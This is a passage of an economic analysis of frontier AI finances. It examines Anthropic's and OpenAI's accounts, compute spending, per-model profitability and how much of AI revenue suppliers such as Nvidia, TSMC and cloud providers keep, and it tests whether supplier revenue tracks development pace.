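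Higher prices also make the compute bill a worse guide to how much computing Anthropic used. If the premium was 40% and the second quarter included no short-term deals, the third-quarter bill would have been $8.4 billion at long-term prices. Computing use would then have grown about 52%, while spending grew 78%. The premium raised suppliers' revenue and reduced Anthropic's profit without providing any more computing.

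The donation charges were unrelated to AI development and were more than three times the size of the loss. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, close to the 8.4% margin it reported for the second quarter. This comparison assumes the second quarter had no such charges.

The adjusted margin fell anyway because the other costs it excludes, mainly share-based pay, fell as a percentage of revenue. Share-based pay is a real cost because issuing new shares to staff leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. When the excluded costs are counted, the business was probably about as profitable in the third quarter as in the second, even though compute was more expensive.

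Discounts in contracts and lower prices on new model versions also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without these price cuts, revenue would have grown about 52% if customers had bought the same amount.

### Why the net loss was so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

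Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that convert into a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price then quadruples, the investor can convert the notes into shares worth $4 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the company's debt has grown by $3 billion, so it records a $3 billion loss. The company has not paid out any cash, and its reported loss would have been smaller if investors had valued it less highly.

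Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes effectively converted, which would mean the loss reflects past increases in Anthropic's value. Such increases can also appear as a profit for a supplier that owns part of the company, as they did for Amazon in 2025. An analyst who compared the two companies' net results could easily conclude that the supplier was thriving at the developer's expense, even though both figures reflected investors valuing the developer more highly.

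Despite Anthropic's operating loss, its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. Pay in shares explains part of the gap, because it counts as a cost but uses no cash. Interest on Anthropic's large cash reserves and the timing of payments probably explain some of the rest. However, cash flow can overstate how well a fast-growing company is doing if customers pay before its own bills fall due.

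### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI's audited 2025 results became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion.

Nearly half of the costs, roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. That was about $1.30 for every dollar OpenAI earned from customers. Even if OpenAI had spent all of its revenue on the Microsoft bill, it would have needed about $4 billion more from investors or lenders.

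Anthropic lost less than OpenAI in 2025, but its loss still exceeded its revenue. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion, based on projections that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025. That is about $2.16 spent for every dollar of revenue, compared with $2.60 at OpenAI. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.04 per dollar of revenue.

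There is less evidence for OpenAI's more recent results. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about −122% in the first quarter of 2026, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* is the source for that report, and it is an investor newsletter whose publisher has a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was −35%.

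OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the company's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so that report looks about right.

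A run rate leaves out costs, and OpenAI's costs are rising too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to average almost $15 billion in each of the other three to match that spending. That is an annual rate of $59 billion, far above its August run rate. Unless it spends less than planned, OpenAI will probably pay more for compute in 2026 than it receives from customers.

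### Why nobody can see Google DeepMind's profit

Google Cloud and Google Search both earn money from DeepMind's Gemini models, but Alphabet does not publish how much of their income comes from DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's costs are almost as hard to find. Outsiders don't know how Alphabet divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses, which is largely why Epoch AI can give only a wide range for DeepMind's computing power.

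Even complete internal records would not settle how much DeepMind earns. Suppose Gemini helps Google Search earn an extra $10 billion a year, and DeepMind's costs are $5 billion. DeepMind loses $2 billion if Alphabet credits it with 30% of the extra income, and makes $2 billion if Alphabet credits it with 70%. Alphabet would have to choose the percentage itself, because DeepMind doesn't sell its models to Google Search at a market price.

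Google's profits are much larger than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but nobody outside Alphabet can tell how much of them comes from frontier models. Any test of developers' profits therefore has to rely mostly on Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has published seven quarters of results, while OpenAI's figures come from occasional leaks.

### Investing faster makes profits fall

An AI developer usually deducts research spending from profit in the year it spends the money. If it spends $4 billion this year on computing for experiments and training, its operating profit falls by $4 billion this year, even if the resulting model won't earn anything until next year. A cloud provider spreads the cost of its chips over several years.

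Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue, $7 billion of other costs and $2 billion of research spending, so it makes a profit of $1 billion. If it doubles its research spending to speed up its next model, it loses $1 billion, while its cloud provider's revenue rises by $2 billion. The loss in this case is a sign of faster development rather than of trouble.

Conversely, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining its next model could improve its fourth-quarter profit if the company uses the spare chips to serve paying customers.

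Losses are not reliable evidence of fast development either. Anthropic's third-quarter loss reflected more compute, higher compute prices, cheaper models for customers and donations to charity. Of these, only the extra compute could have made its models improve faster, and some of it went to serving customers.

The prospectus that reported this loss also included a new warning that Anthropic may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress". This means AI has sped up development so much that one year brings as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model has reached the threshold, but a company can evidently report a loss while expecting much faster progress.

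Anthropic's operating profit will get harder to compare between years as the company starts to own more of its equipment. Until now it has mostly rented chips, and the rent includes the provider's financing costs. Suppose it stops renting $10 billion of chips and borrows to buy them instead. A provider that wanted its money back over five years with a 10% return would charge about $2.6 billion a year. If Anthropic owned the chips and depreciated them over the same five years, it would record $2.0 billion a year of depreciation, and its operating profit would be about $0.6 billion a year higher. Interest on the loan, which is deducted after operating profit, might cancel the whole gain.

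### Treating each model as a business

Supporters of the developers argue that the business is profitable even though the annual accounts don't show it. They say a developer should treat each model as a separate project and compare the income from selling access to it with what that model cost, including training. A company can lose money every year even if all of its models make a profit.

In the example below, a developer trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Each model brings in revenue of three times its training cost, and serving it costs as much as training it. Training costs quadruple with each model until the fourth year, when they level off.

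| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of serving it | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $3bn | $1bn | $4bn | −$2bn |
| 3 | $12bn | $4bn | $16bn | −$8bn |
| 4 | $48bn | $16bn | $16bn | +$16bn |

The first model costs $2 billion to train and serve and brings in $3 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. The second makes a profit of $4 billion. But the company's losses grow until the fourth year, because it is always paying for a model four times as expensive as the one it is selling.

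If *m* is what a model earns after serving costs for each dollar of training, and *g* is how many times more the next model costs to train, then:

company's result = last year's training cost × (*m* − *g*)

A model makes money if *m* is above 1, but the company makes money only if *m* is above *g*. In the example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 4 until it falls to 1 in the last year. A developer whose training costs quadruple every year would need each model to earn four times its training cost to break even.

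Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this test. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it (at most $3.0 billion) on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its non-compute costs were about $8.0 billion. Subtracting those costs and the compute cost of serving customers from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves at least $5.3 billion.

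Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If the models it trained that year brought in all of its revenue in the first half of 2026, they earned back their training costs within those six months, even after deducting staff and other expenses. The company still made an operating loss because it spent the remaining $6.0 billion or so of its compute budget on research and other uses besides serving customers.

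The calculation leaves out some relevant costs, because some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic finished in 2026, and part of their training cost falls in that year's research bill. It also counts some unrelated costs, because the $8.0 billion includes the pay of researchers working on future models. The margin is probably wide enough for the conclusion to hold, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI's leaked figures don't separate the cost of serving customers from research clearly enough for the same test.

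### There is always another model to train

The per-model argument assumes that a developer could stop investing in the next model whenever it wanted to collect its profits. Developers' behaviour so far gives little support for this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 at $433 million, less than a twentieth of its bill for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has also kept rising.

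Stopping training would also reduce the income that the argument depends on. In the example, a developer that trained nothing in the fourth year would make $32 billion instead of $16 billion, but in the fifth year its rivals would be selling better models. If it lost 80% of its customers as a result, its earnings after serving costs would fall from $32 billion to $6.4 billion. It would save $16 billion on training but lose $25.6 billion of income the following year, so its training spending does more to maintain its income than to increase it.

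Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is some evidence that customers switch developers quickly. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, although he also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. If so, a better model might not restore growth, and Anthropic would find it harder to recover the cost of training it.

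The results also depend on which costs the developer assigns to a model. Final training runs can be a small part of research compute, as they were at OpenAI in 2024. A model whose final run cost $1 billion might have needed another $3 billion of experiments and failed attempts. If it earned $2 billion after serving costs, it would make a $1 billion profit counting only the final run, but lose $2 billion counting the experiments and failed attempts too. The Anthropic calculation mostly avoids this problem by setting all of 2025's reported training spending against later income.

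However, AI developers can keep spending on new models without losing money indefinitely. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter of 2026 while still paying for future models, because its revenue grew 2.4-fold and its compute bill only 1.6-fold. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, especially since the compute bill grew faster than revenue in the next quarter.

The best measure of Anthropic's underlying profit would count as an expense only the research it needs to keep its present customers, and treat the rest as investment. If half of the $6.0 billion it spent on research in the first half of the year was needed to keep those customers, its operating loss of $0.7 billion would become a profit of $2.3 billion. If all of it was needed, the loss would be unchanged. Anthropic does not publish this split, which depends partly on what its competitors do. Mowshowitz reads the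 prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose business to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and he expects the company to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

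## Working out which layer keeps the surplus

To test who gains from frontier AI, we can follow one developer's revenue through the supply chain and subtract what each layer had to spend. We can learn little from comparing Nvidia's huge operating profit with Anthropic's loss, because many of Nvidia's customers have no frontier model. Four economic theories help explain the result and whether it will last.

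### Scarcity

When supply can't grow quickly, buyers bid up the price, and the seller earns a scarcity rent on top of its costs and normal return. Nishball and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip show how large this rent could be. A cloud company has to charge at least $4.92 an hour to earn its usual return, but a developer could pay up to $12.25 before renting older GB300s became the better deal.

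If Nvidia and the cloud company hold their prices down, the developer keeps the whole difference of $7.33 an hour. If the cloud company charged $8.00 an hour, it would take $3.08 of that difference and raise its annual return from 15.6% to 38%. Nvidia could take a share by charging more for the system.

Rising demand widens this gap, because developers also bid up the price of GB300s. When supply catches up, GB300s get cheaper, the $12.25 ceiling falls and the rent shrinks. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that investors can overpay for even a strong chipmaker if they assume its scarcity rents will last indefinitely.

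Scarcity best explains why memory prices rose sixfold in a year. This explanation also implies that memory makers' 80% margins are among the most likely to fall when new factories open.

### Bargaining

When a few sellers face a few buyers, the price depends on what each side could do without the other. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion using a supplier's chips, before paying for them. Its next-best option would earn it $6 billion after all costs. The chips cost the supplier $2 billion to make. Any price between $2 billion and $4 billion leaves both sides better off, and two equally strong bargainers would settle on about $3 billion.

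If rising demand doubles what the developer can earn either way, the most it would pay rises to $8 billion and the midpoint to $5 billion. If more chips then reach the market and the developer's next-best option improves from $12 billion to $16 billion, the midpoint falls back to $3 billion.

Chip and memory suppliers seem to have the stronger position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the layers using a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Frontier models score about 1,150 and cloud providers 1,410, compared with 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, where TSMC has 90% of the market. Concentration gives sellers the power to raise prices, but they don't always use it. TSMC barely raised its prices during the boom, while memory makers, whose market is less concentrated,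 raised theirs enormously.

Long contracts also delay the effects of bargaining. According to Sacra, Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are about 65 times the $13.8 billion of future services that its customers had contracted to buy as of the end of September. If demand rises, Anthropic keeps the gain on any capacity it has already reserved at a fixed price, but if supply catches up and rental prices fall, it still pays the old price while its customers look for cheaper models.

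### Mark-ups on top of mark-ups

If a supplier and a developer both have market power, each adds its own mark-up, and users pay more than they would if one company did both jobs. Suppose an AI service costs $20 per customer to provide. It would attract 100 customers if it were free, and would lose one for every dollar added to the price. The table shows what happens if every firm sets its most profitable price.

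| Who provides the service | Price to users | Customers | Supplier's profit | Developer's profit | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company doing both jobs | $60 | 40 | $1,600 combined | – | $800 |
| One supplier and one developer | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| Many competing suppliers and one developer | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |

If demand grew so that 140 people would use a free service, the separate supplier and developer would each make 2.25 times as much profit as before, and the supplier would still earn twice as much as the developer. By contrast, competition among suppliers in the original example would quadruple both the developer's profit and the users' gain.

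Companies can avoid the double mark-up by operating in several layers, as Google does. Frost and colleagues find that the largest American AI companies were active in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and are now in three or four. But this theory matters less during a chip shortage, because the number of chips then limits how many customers a developer can serve, and the mark-ups mostly affect who gets the money.

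Two formal models apply similar reasoning to AI developers and the app companies that buy from them. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), one developer sells to two competing app companies. As computing gets cheaper, the developer and consumers gain, but the app companies' profits may fall. The model takes the cost of computing as given, so it can't show how much of the saving a chipmaker would keep.

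*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a developer that competes with the app companies it supplies and can hurt them without raising its prices. It assumes a single developer, although it acknowledges that software for switching between models is making customers less dependent on any one of them. When there are several developers, an app company can switch if its supplier becomes a competitor. After Anthropic launched a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

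### Owning what rivals can't copy

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that when rivals can copy an invention, the inventor often loses the profit to whoever owns the other assets the invention needs, such as factories, sales networks or customer service. EMI invented the CT scanner, for example, but lost the market to companies such as General Electric that were better at selling and servicing medical equipment.

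AI models are fairly easy to replace. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026). *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) predicts that models will become more like commodities because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can copy them. It predicts that chip designers and foundries will keep more of the value, though with fluctuations.

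Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that models with freely available weights move profits along the supply chain rather than eliminating them. Besides the model itself, customers need computing capacity, software, security and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, paused new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it.

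Under Teece's theory, rising demand rewards companies that already control computing capacity. When supply catches up, capacity is no longer scarce, and profits should move to companies with loyal customers, trusted products or useful private data. Some of these companies are AI developers, but Microsoft and Google have the same advantages.

The evidence on customer loyalty is mixed. In mid-2025, customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, although the open models performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 62% in January. They still processed almost three times as many tokens as in January, because total traffic grew so quickly.

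### Dividing $100 of revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts make it possible to estimate how much rent each layer earns from $100 of developer revenue. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- **Anthropic:** It spends $58 on compute. The $12 of charges for matching employees' donations doesn't count as a cost of providing AI, which leaves $8.50 of operating profit. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so about $10 billion is at work in the business. A normal 10% return on that takes $1.50.
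- **Cloud providers:** The $58 divides in the same proportions as Epoch AI's data-centre costs, with 60% for servers, 7% for electricity and 33% for everything else. Providers earn 15.6% a year on servers over five years, as on a typical GB300 contract, and only a normal return on the rest.
- **Nvidia:** It makes all the accelerators and receives 80% of what providers spend on servers, which is a guess. Its operating margin is 67%, and a normal return on its equity and past research takes about 8% of its revenue.
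- **Memory makers and TSMC:** They receive the same shares of Nvidia's production costs as they do for its B200 chip. Rent makes up 60% of the memory makers' revenue and half of TSMC's, which are rough guesses based on their margins.
- **Power suppliers:** A quarter of the electricity bill is rent.

| Layer | Money received | Costs and normal return | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100.0 | $93.0 | $7.0 |
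| Cloud providers | $58.0 | $53.5 | $4.5 |
| Nvidia | $18.4 | $7.5 | $10.9 |
| Memory makers | $2.1 | $0.8 | $1.3 |
| TSMC | $1.5 | $0.8 | $0.7 |
| Power suppliers | $4.1 | $3.1 | $1.0 |

Each layer pays the ones below it, so adding up any column but the last would count some money twice. Suppliers earn about $18 of rent and Anthropic $7, so suppliers keep 72% of the total, including 43% that goes to Nvidia.

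Nvidia's figure is probably too high for Anthropic, which also uses chips that Google and Amazon designed. If those made up half of its servers, Nvidia's rent would fall to about $5.50. Google, Amazon and the companies that help them make chips would keep the difference, unless they passed some of it on to Anthropic through lower prices.

### The assumption that matters most

| Change to the assumptions | Suppliers' rent | Anthropic's rent | Suppliers' share |
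|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18.4 | $7.0 | 72% |
| Short-term compute cost 40% more than long-term compute | $24.0 | $7.0 | 77% |
| Servers earn money for three years instead of five | $11.0 | $7.0 | 61% |
| Half of Anthropic's research compute is investment in growth | $18.4 | $26.3 | 41% |

How long servers last mostly affects which supplier gains. If they last only three years, cloud providers lose about $11 for every $100 of Anthropic's revenue, while Nvidia's rent rises to about $18 because providers have to replace servers sooner.

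The treatment of research spending matters much more. If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill went to research and other purposes besides serving customers, roughly as in the first half of the year, that spending came to about $39 of every $100 of revenue. The 72% figure counts all of it as a cost of staying in business. If Anthropic could have cut more than about 29% of this spending without losing its present customers, it kept more of the surplus than all its suppliers combined, and its accounts don't rule that out.

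### Did developers take over in 2026?

Nishball and colleagues argued in May 2026 that infrastructure companies had captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, but that developers were now capturing it. Their main evidence was that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% in a few months. Better chips and software had made tokens much cheaper to produce, and Nvidia and TSMC had not raised their prices to match. Anthropic's margin on its Opus models probably rose even though the company had cut their price by two-thirds in November 2025.

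The size of the margin depends on which costs it includes. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's accounts give three very different answers:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin |
|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers | At least 82% |
| All compute and infrastructure | 45% |
| All operating costs | −4% |

The 82% is close to the margin in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A margin that high means Anthropic makes a lot of money on each extra sale. The −4% means it spent all of that money, and a little more, on research, staff and other costs.

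Both sides can therefore be right. Developers began to keep much more of each sale, but competition pushed them to spend the gain on better models, and much of that spending went back to suppliers. A rising inference margin can increase suppliers' revenue by giving developers more money to spend on research.

Anthropic's accounts still support the claim that the balance shifted. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, which is $250 of compute for every $100 of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent $48 per $100 of revenue. If rent was about 32% of the bill throughout, as in the division above, suppliers' rent fell from $79 to $15 per $100 of revenue. It then rose to $18 in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term compute.

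Later forecasts from the same firm were less successful. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic instead made an operating loss, though its operating profit would have passed $1 billion without the donation charges.

Nishball and colleagues also expected AI developers to avoid a price war, because none had enough compute to serve the whole market. But by August OpenAI was cutting its prices aggressively to attract software developers, and its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic now charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5, down from $5 for Opus 4.5. It charges $10 for Fable 5.1, though, which fits Nishball and colleagues' prediction that Anthropic would sell more expensive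 models to customers who could afford them.

The claim that developers were taking all the value was exaggerated even in May. The same article lists cloud companies and memory makers among the winners, and TSMC's gross margin rose over the year despite its restraint on prices.

### Why Nvidia might hold its prices down

Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia could charge about 40% more for Vera Rubin systems and still offer customers a better deal than its previous generation. If all the servers in the division above rose in price by that much and providers passed on the increase, Anthropic would pay about $14 more for every $100 of revenue, which is twice its estimated rent. Developers' gains in 2026 therefore depended heavily on Nvidia choosing not to charge more.

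One reason for Nvidia to limit its prices is that customers can develop their own chips. Nvidia makes about $67 of operating profit on every $100 of sales. Raising prices by 10% would add $10 to that profit, but losing 13% of its sales would cancel the gain. During a shortage few customers can leave, because rival chips need the same scarce memory and TSMC capacity. Over several years, though, higher prices would give Google and Amazon more reason to expand their chip programmes. Anthropic also has a chip team of 15 people, according to a report in The Information that Sacra cites.

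Antitrust law also gives Nvidia a reason not to raise prices sharply, because regulators already watch it closely and a steep rise during a shortage would attract more attention. Nvidia has less conspicuous ways to charge more, such as its higher networking prices for smaller cloud companies. Nishball and colleagues think it could also make a 60% margin on the memory modules in Vera Rubin systems. Memory that cost Nvidia $10 per gigabyte would then sell for $25, and Nvidia's profit would rise even if its processor prices stayed the same.

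TSMC has long charged less than it could during shortages because it wants customers to stay when demand is weak. Nishball and colleagues expect it to ask for longer commitments and advance payments rather than much higher prices. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more. Higher prices might benefit Nvidia, because rivals with lower margins would find them harder to pay.

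Nvidia also benefits from having many financially healthy customers. If a few giant cloud companies bought nearly all of its chips, they could demand lower prices. Nvidia's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to leave developers some profit, though probably a minor one compared with its chip sales.

### What users keep

Users may gain more than developers and suppliers combined. If customers would have paid $150 for services that cost them $100, they keep $50 of surplus, about twice the $25 of rent that Anthropic and its suppliers share.

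There is little good evidence on how much customers would pay. SemiAnalysis, where Nishball and his colleagues work, has spent on Claude at an annual rate of up to $10.95 million. It says it would pay $150 per million input tokens for a fast version of Anthropic's Mythos model, six times the price Anthropic announced for the standard version. But SemiAnalysis is an unusually enthusiastic customer, and users differ in how much they value speed.

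Some of what an AI customer gains also comes at other companies' expense. SemiAnalysis says that Claude helps it win market share from competitors. Once those competitors use AI just as well, all of these companies, including SemiAnalysis, may have to cut their prices, which would pass much of the benefit to their customers.

Large estimates of AI's potential don't show which layer keeps the surplus. Anthropic's prospectus points to more than $40 trillion a year of economic value from knowledge workers, but Lorica notes that this differs from the revenue available to AI developers. It also doesn't measure users' gains from AI, since people already produce most of that value without it.

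Even so, a fairly small gain for users would mean that suppliers don't keep most of the surplus. In the division above, suppliers earn about $11 more rent than Anthropic for every $100 users spend. Suppliers therefore keep more than half of the surplus only if users gain less than $11 per $100 spent, which would mean that users pay, on average, at least 90% of what the service is worth to them.

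## Testing whether supplier revenue follows development pace better than developer profit

A supplier's revenue could follow the pace of AI development even if the supplier kept none of the surplus, so whether it does needs a separate test. Supplier revenue would have to grow faster when development speeds up and more slowly when it slows down, and follow these changes more reliably than developers' profits do. No well-known study appears to have checked both conditions. Some researchers use revenue as a convenient proxy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, uses Nvidia's revenue as an approximate measure of growth in chip sales, but not as a measure of AI progress.

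### Setting up the test

The main measure of pace has to be the Epoch Capabilities Index, because Epoch AI infers most chip sales from Nvidia's accounts.

Nvidia's quarters end about four weeks after Anthropic's, so their revenues need to be aligned before they are compared. One way is to assume, as Epoch AI does, that Nvidia sells the same amount every day within a quarter. Nvidia's quarter to 25 October 2026 covers 66 of the 92 days in Anthropic's third quarter, and Nvidia's previous quarter covers the other 26. Combining the two in those proportions gives data-centre revenue of $103.5 billion for July to September, compared with the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported for its own quarter. The adjustment changes growth on the previous quarter from 21% to 22%, so the mismatch matters little while sales rise steadily.

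The test should then compare changes rather than levels, using percentage growth for revenue and points gained for the index. Profit has no meaningful growth rate when a loss turns into a gain, so the test has to use the change in operating margin instead.

The test also has to allow for the delay between a chip's sale and any improvement in a model, because someone must first install the chip and train the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of that year the company needed only weeks. Nvidia can also record revenue before a cloud provider receives the chips, for example when it sells to a company that builds servers.

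Supplier revenue can also rise after AI advances. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and in April the company signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google. In both cases, a successful product came first and orders for computing followed. A lead-lag analysis can test for both patterns by comparing supplier revenue growth in each quarter with capability gains several quarters earlier and later, to see which time gap fits best.

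Finally, the test should use the relationship found in earlier quarters to predict later ones, because it is easy to find a lag that fits a short series after the fact.

### Seven quarters side by side

The table starts in early 2025, when Anthropic's published quarterly results begin. The capability score is the record at the end of the quarter, and a range means the record was between two known values. Computing power covers all AI chips sold by the end of the quarter, in millions of H100-equivalents. It combines two of Epoch AI's estimates.

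| Anthropic's quarter | Nvidia data-centre revenue, quarter ending four weeks later | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | Record capability score | Computing power sold to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $39.1bn | $0.4bn | Loss | 143–150 | 7–12m |
| Q2 2025 | $41.1bn | $0.8bn | Loss | 143–150 | 12m |
| Q3 2025 | $51.2bn | $1.4bn | Loss | 150 | 16m |
| Q4 2025 | $62.3bn | $2.0bn | Loss | 155 | 20m |
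| Q1 2026 | $75.2bn | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | 155–169 | 20–31m |
| Q2 2026 | $89.0bn | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | 155–169 | 31m |
| Q3 2026 | $107.6bn | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 169 | Over 31m |

Two of Anthropic's revenue figures come from subtraction. Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, and Tully gives $1.16 billion for the first half, which leaves $373 million for the first quarter. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is less certain because it relies on a projected total for the year. The same projection includes a loss of about $5.2 billion for the year.

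At first sight, supplier revenue seems to follow development pace better than developer profit does. Nvidia's revenue, computing power and the record score all rise in every row, although a record can never fall. Anthropic's operating result goes from loss to profit and back to loss.

Nvidia's revenue and the capability record may also have sped up together. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 10% and 5% in the first two quarters of the table, then between 18% and 25% in each later quarter. The capability record rose 7 points in the first nine months of 2025, 5 points in the last three, and nearly 5 points a quarter since.

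If chips take a quarter or more to install, however, the chips Nvidia sold in autumn 2025 can't explain much of the progress in models released that autumn. Nvidia's slow growth in early 2025 may also have had little to do with AI development. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed for China made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them. Taking 15% off the January 2025 quarter leaves $30.3 billion of other sales. If sales to China had fallen to almost nothing by July, other sales grew to $41.1 billion in two quarters, or 16–17% a quarter. That is the same rate as in 2024, so without China there is hardly any slowdown to compare with the capability record.

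### Why Anthropic's profit swings so much

Revenue fluctuates less than profit at almost any company, because profit is the difference between two larger numbers. Nolan puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they had been 5% lower, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $0.3 billion instead of a loss of $567 million, and the table would show one change of sign instead of two. If Anthropic's revenue had been 5% lower, revenue would still have grown by 39% that quarter, instead of 47%.

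For a profitable company, the effect of a 1% rise in costs is easy to calculate:

percentage fall in profit = costs ÷ profit

Anthropic had costs of $10.6 billion and a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so a 1% rise in costs would have cut its profit by 11%. Nvidia had costs of $38.3 billion and a profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, so a 1% rise in costs would have cut its profit by 0.5%.

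Even Anthropic found its profit hard to predict. In May 2026, with six weeks of the quarter left, it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue came in 6% above that forecast, while operating profit was $974 million, 74% above it. The profit forecast was further off than this suggests, because it left out share-based pay, which the $974 million result counts as an expense. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 19%, which also leaves out share-based pay, implies a profit of about $2.2 billion, nearly four times the forecast.

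### Revenue and profit on both sides

Comparing a supplier's revenue with a developer's profit changes two things at once. A fair comparison needs all four combinations.

| | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier (Nvidia)** | Data-centre revenue rose every quarter, by 5–25%, and 2.1-fold in the latest year | Rose 2.2-fold in the latest year |
| **Developer (Anthropic)** | Rose every quarter, by 42–144%, and 12-fold in the latest year | Changed sign twice |

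Anthropic's revenue is a much better guide to the pace of development than its profit. At Nvidia the two are about equally useful, since it reported that total revenue rose 20% and operating profit 22% in the latest quarter. Profit is therefore a weak indicator when a company is close to breaking even, and suppliers can be in that position too. CoreWeave has grown quickly while making a net loss, so its profit has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

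Faster development can also reduce a developer's profit, so a test should allow for a negative relationship between the two. OpenAI's two leaked results are too few to test this, and Anthropic's margin has gone up and down while the capability record kept rising.

Supplier revenue and developer revenue are much more evenly matched as measures of how fast frontier AI is developing. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from recent models, but it also depends on how the company is doing against its rivals. In the third quarter of 2026, frontier AI was developing quickly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the capability record to 169, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%.

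Nvidia sells to most of the industry, so it loses little revenue when customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI. The combined revenue of all the developers would have the same advantage, but OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts and Alphabet doesn't report Google DeepMind separately. Supplier revenue clearly follows the pace of development better than developer profit does, but on these figures it isn't clearly a better measure than developer revenue.

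### Almost anything that rises will match

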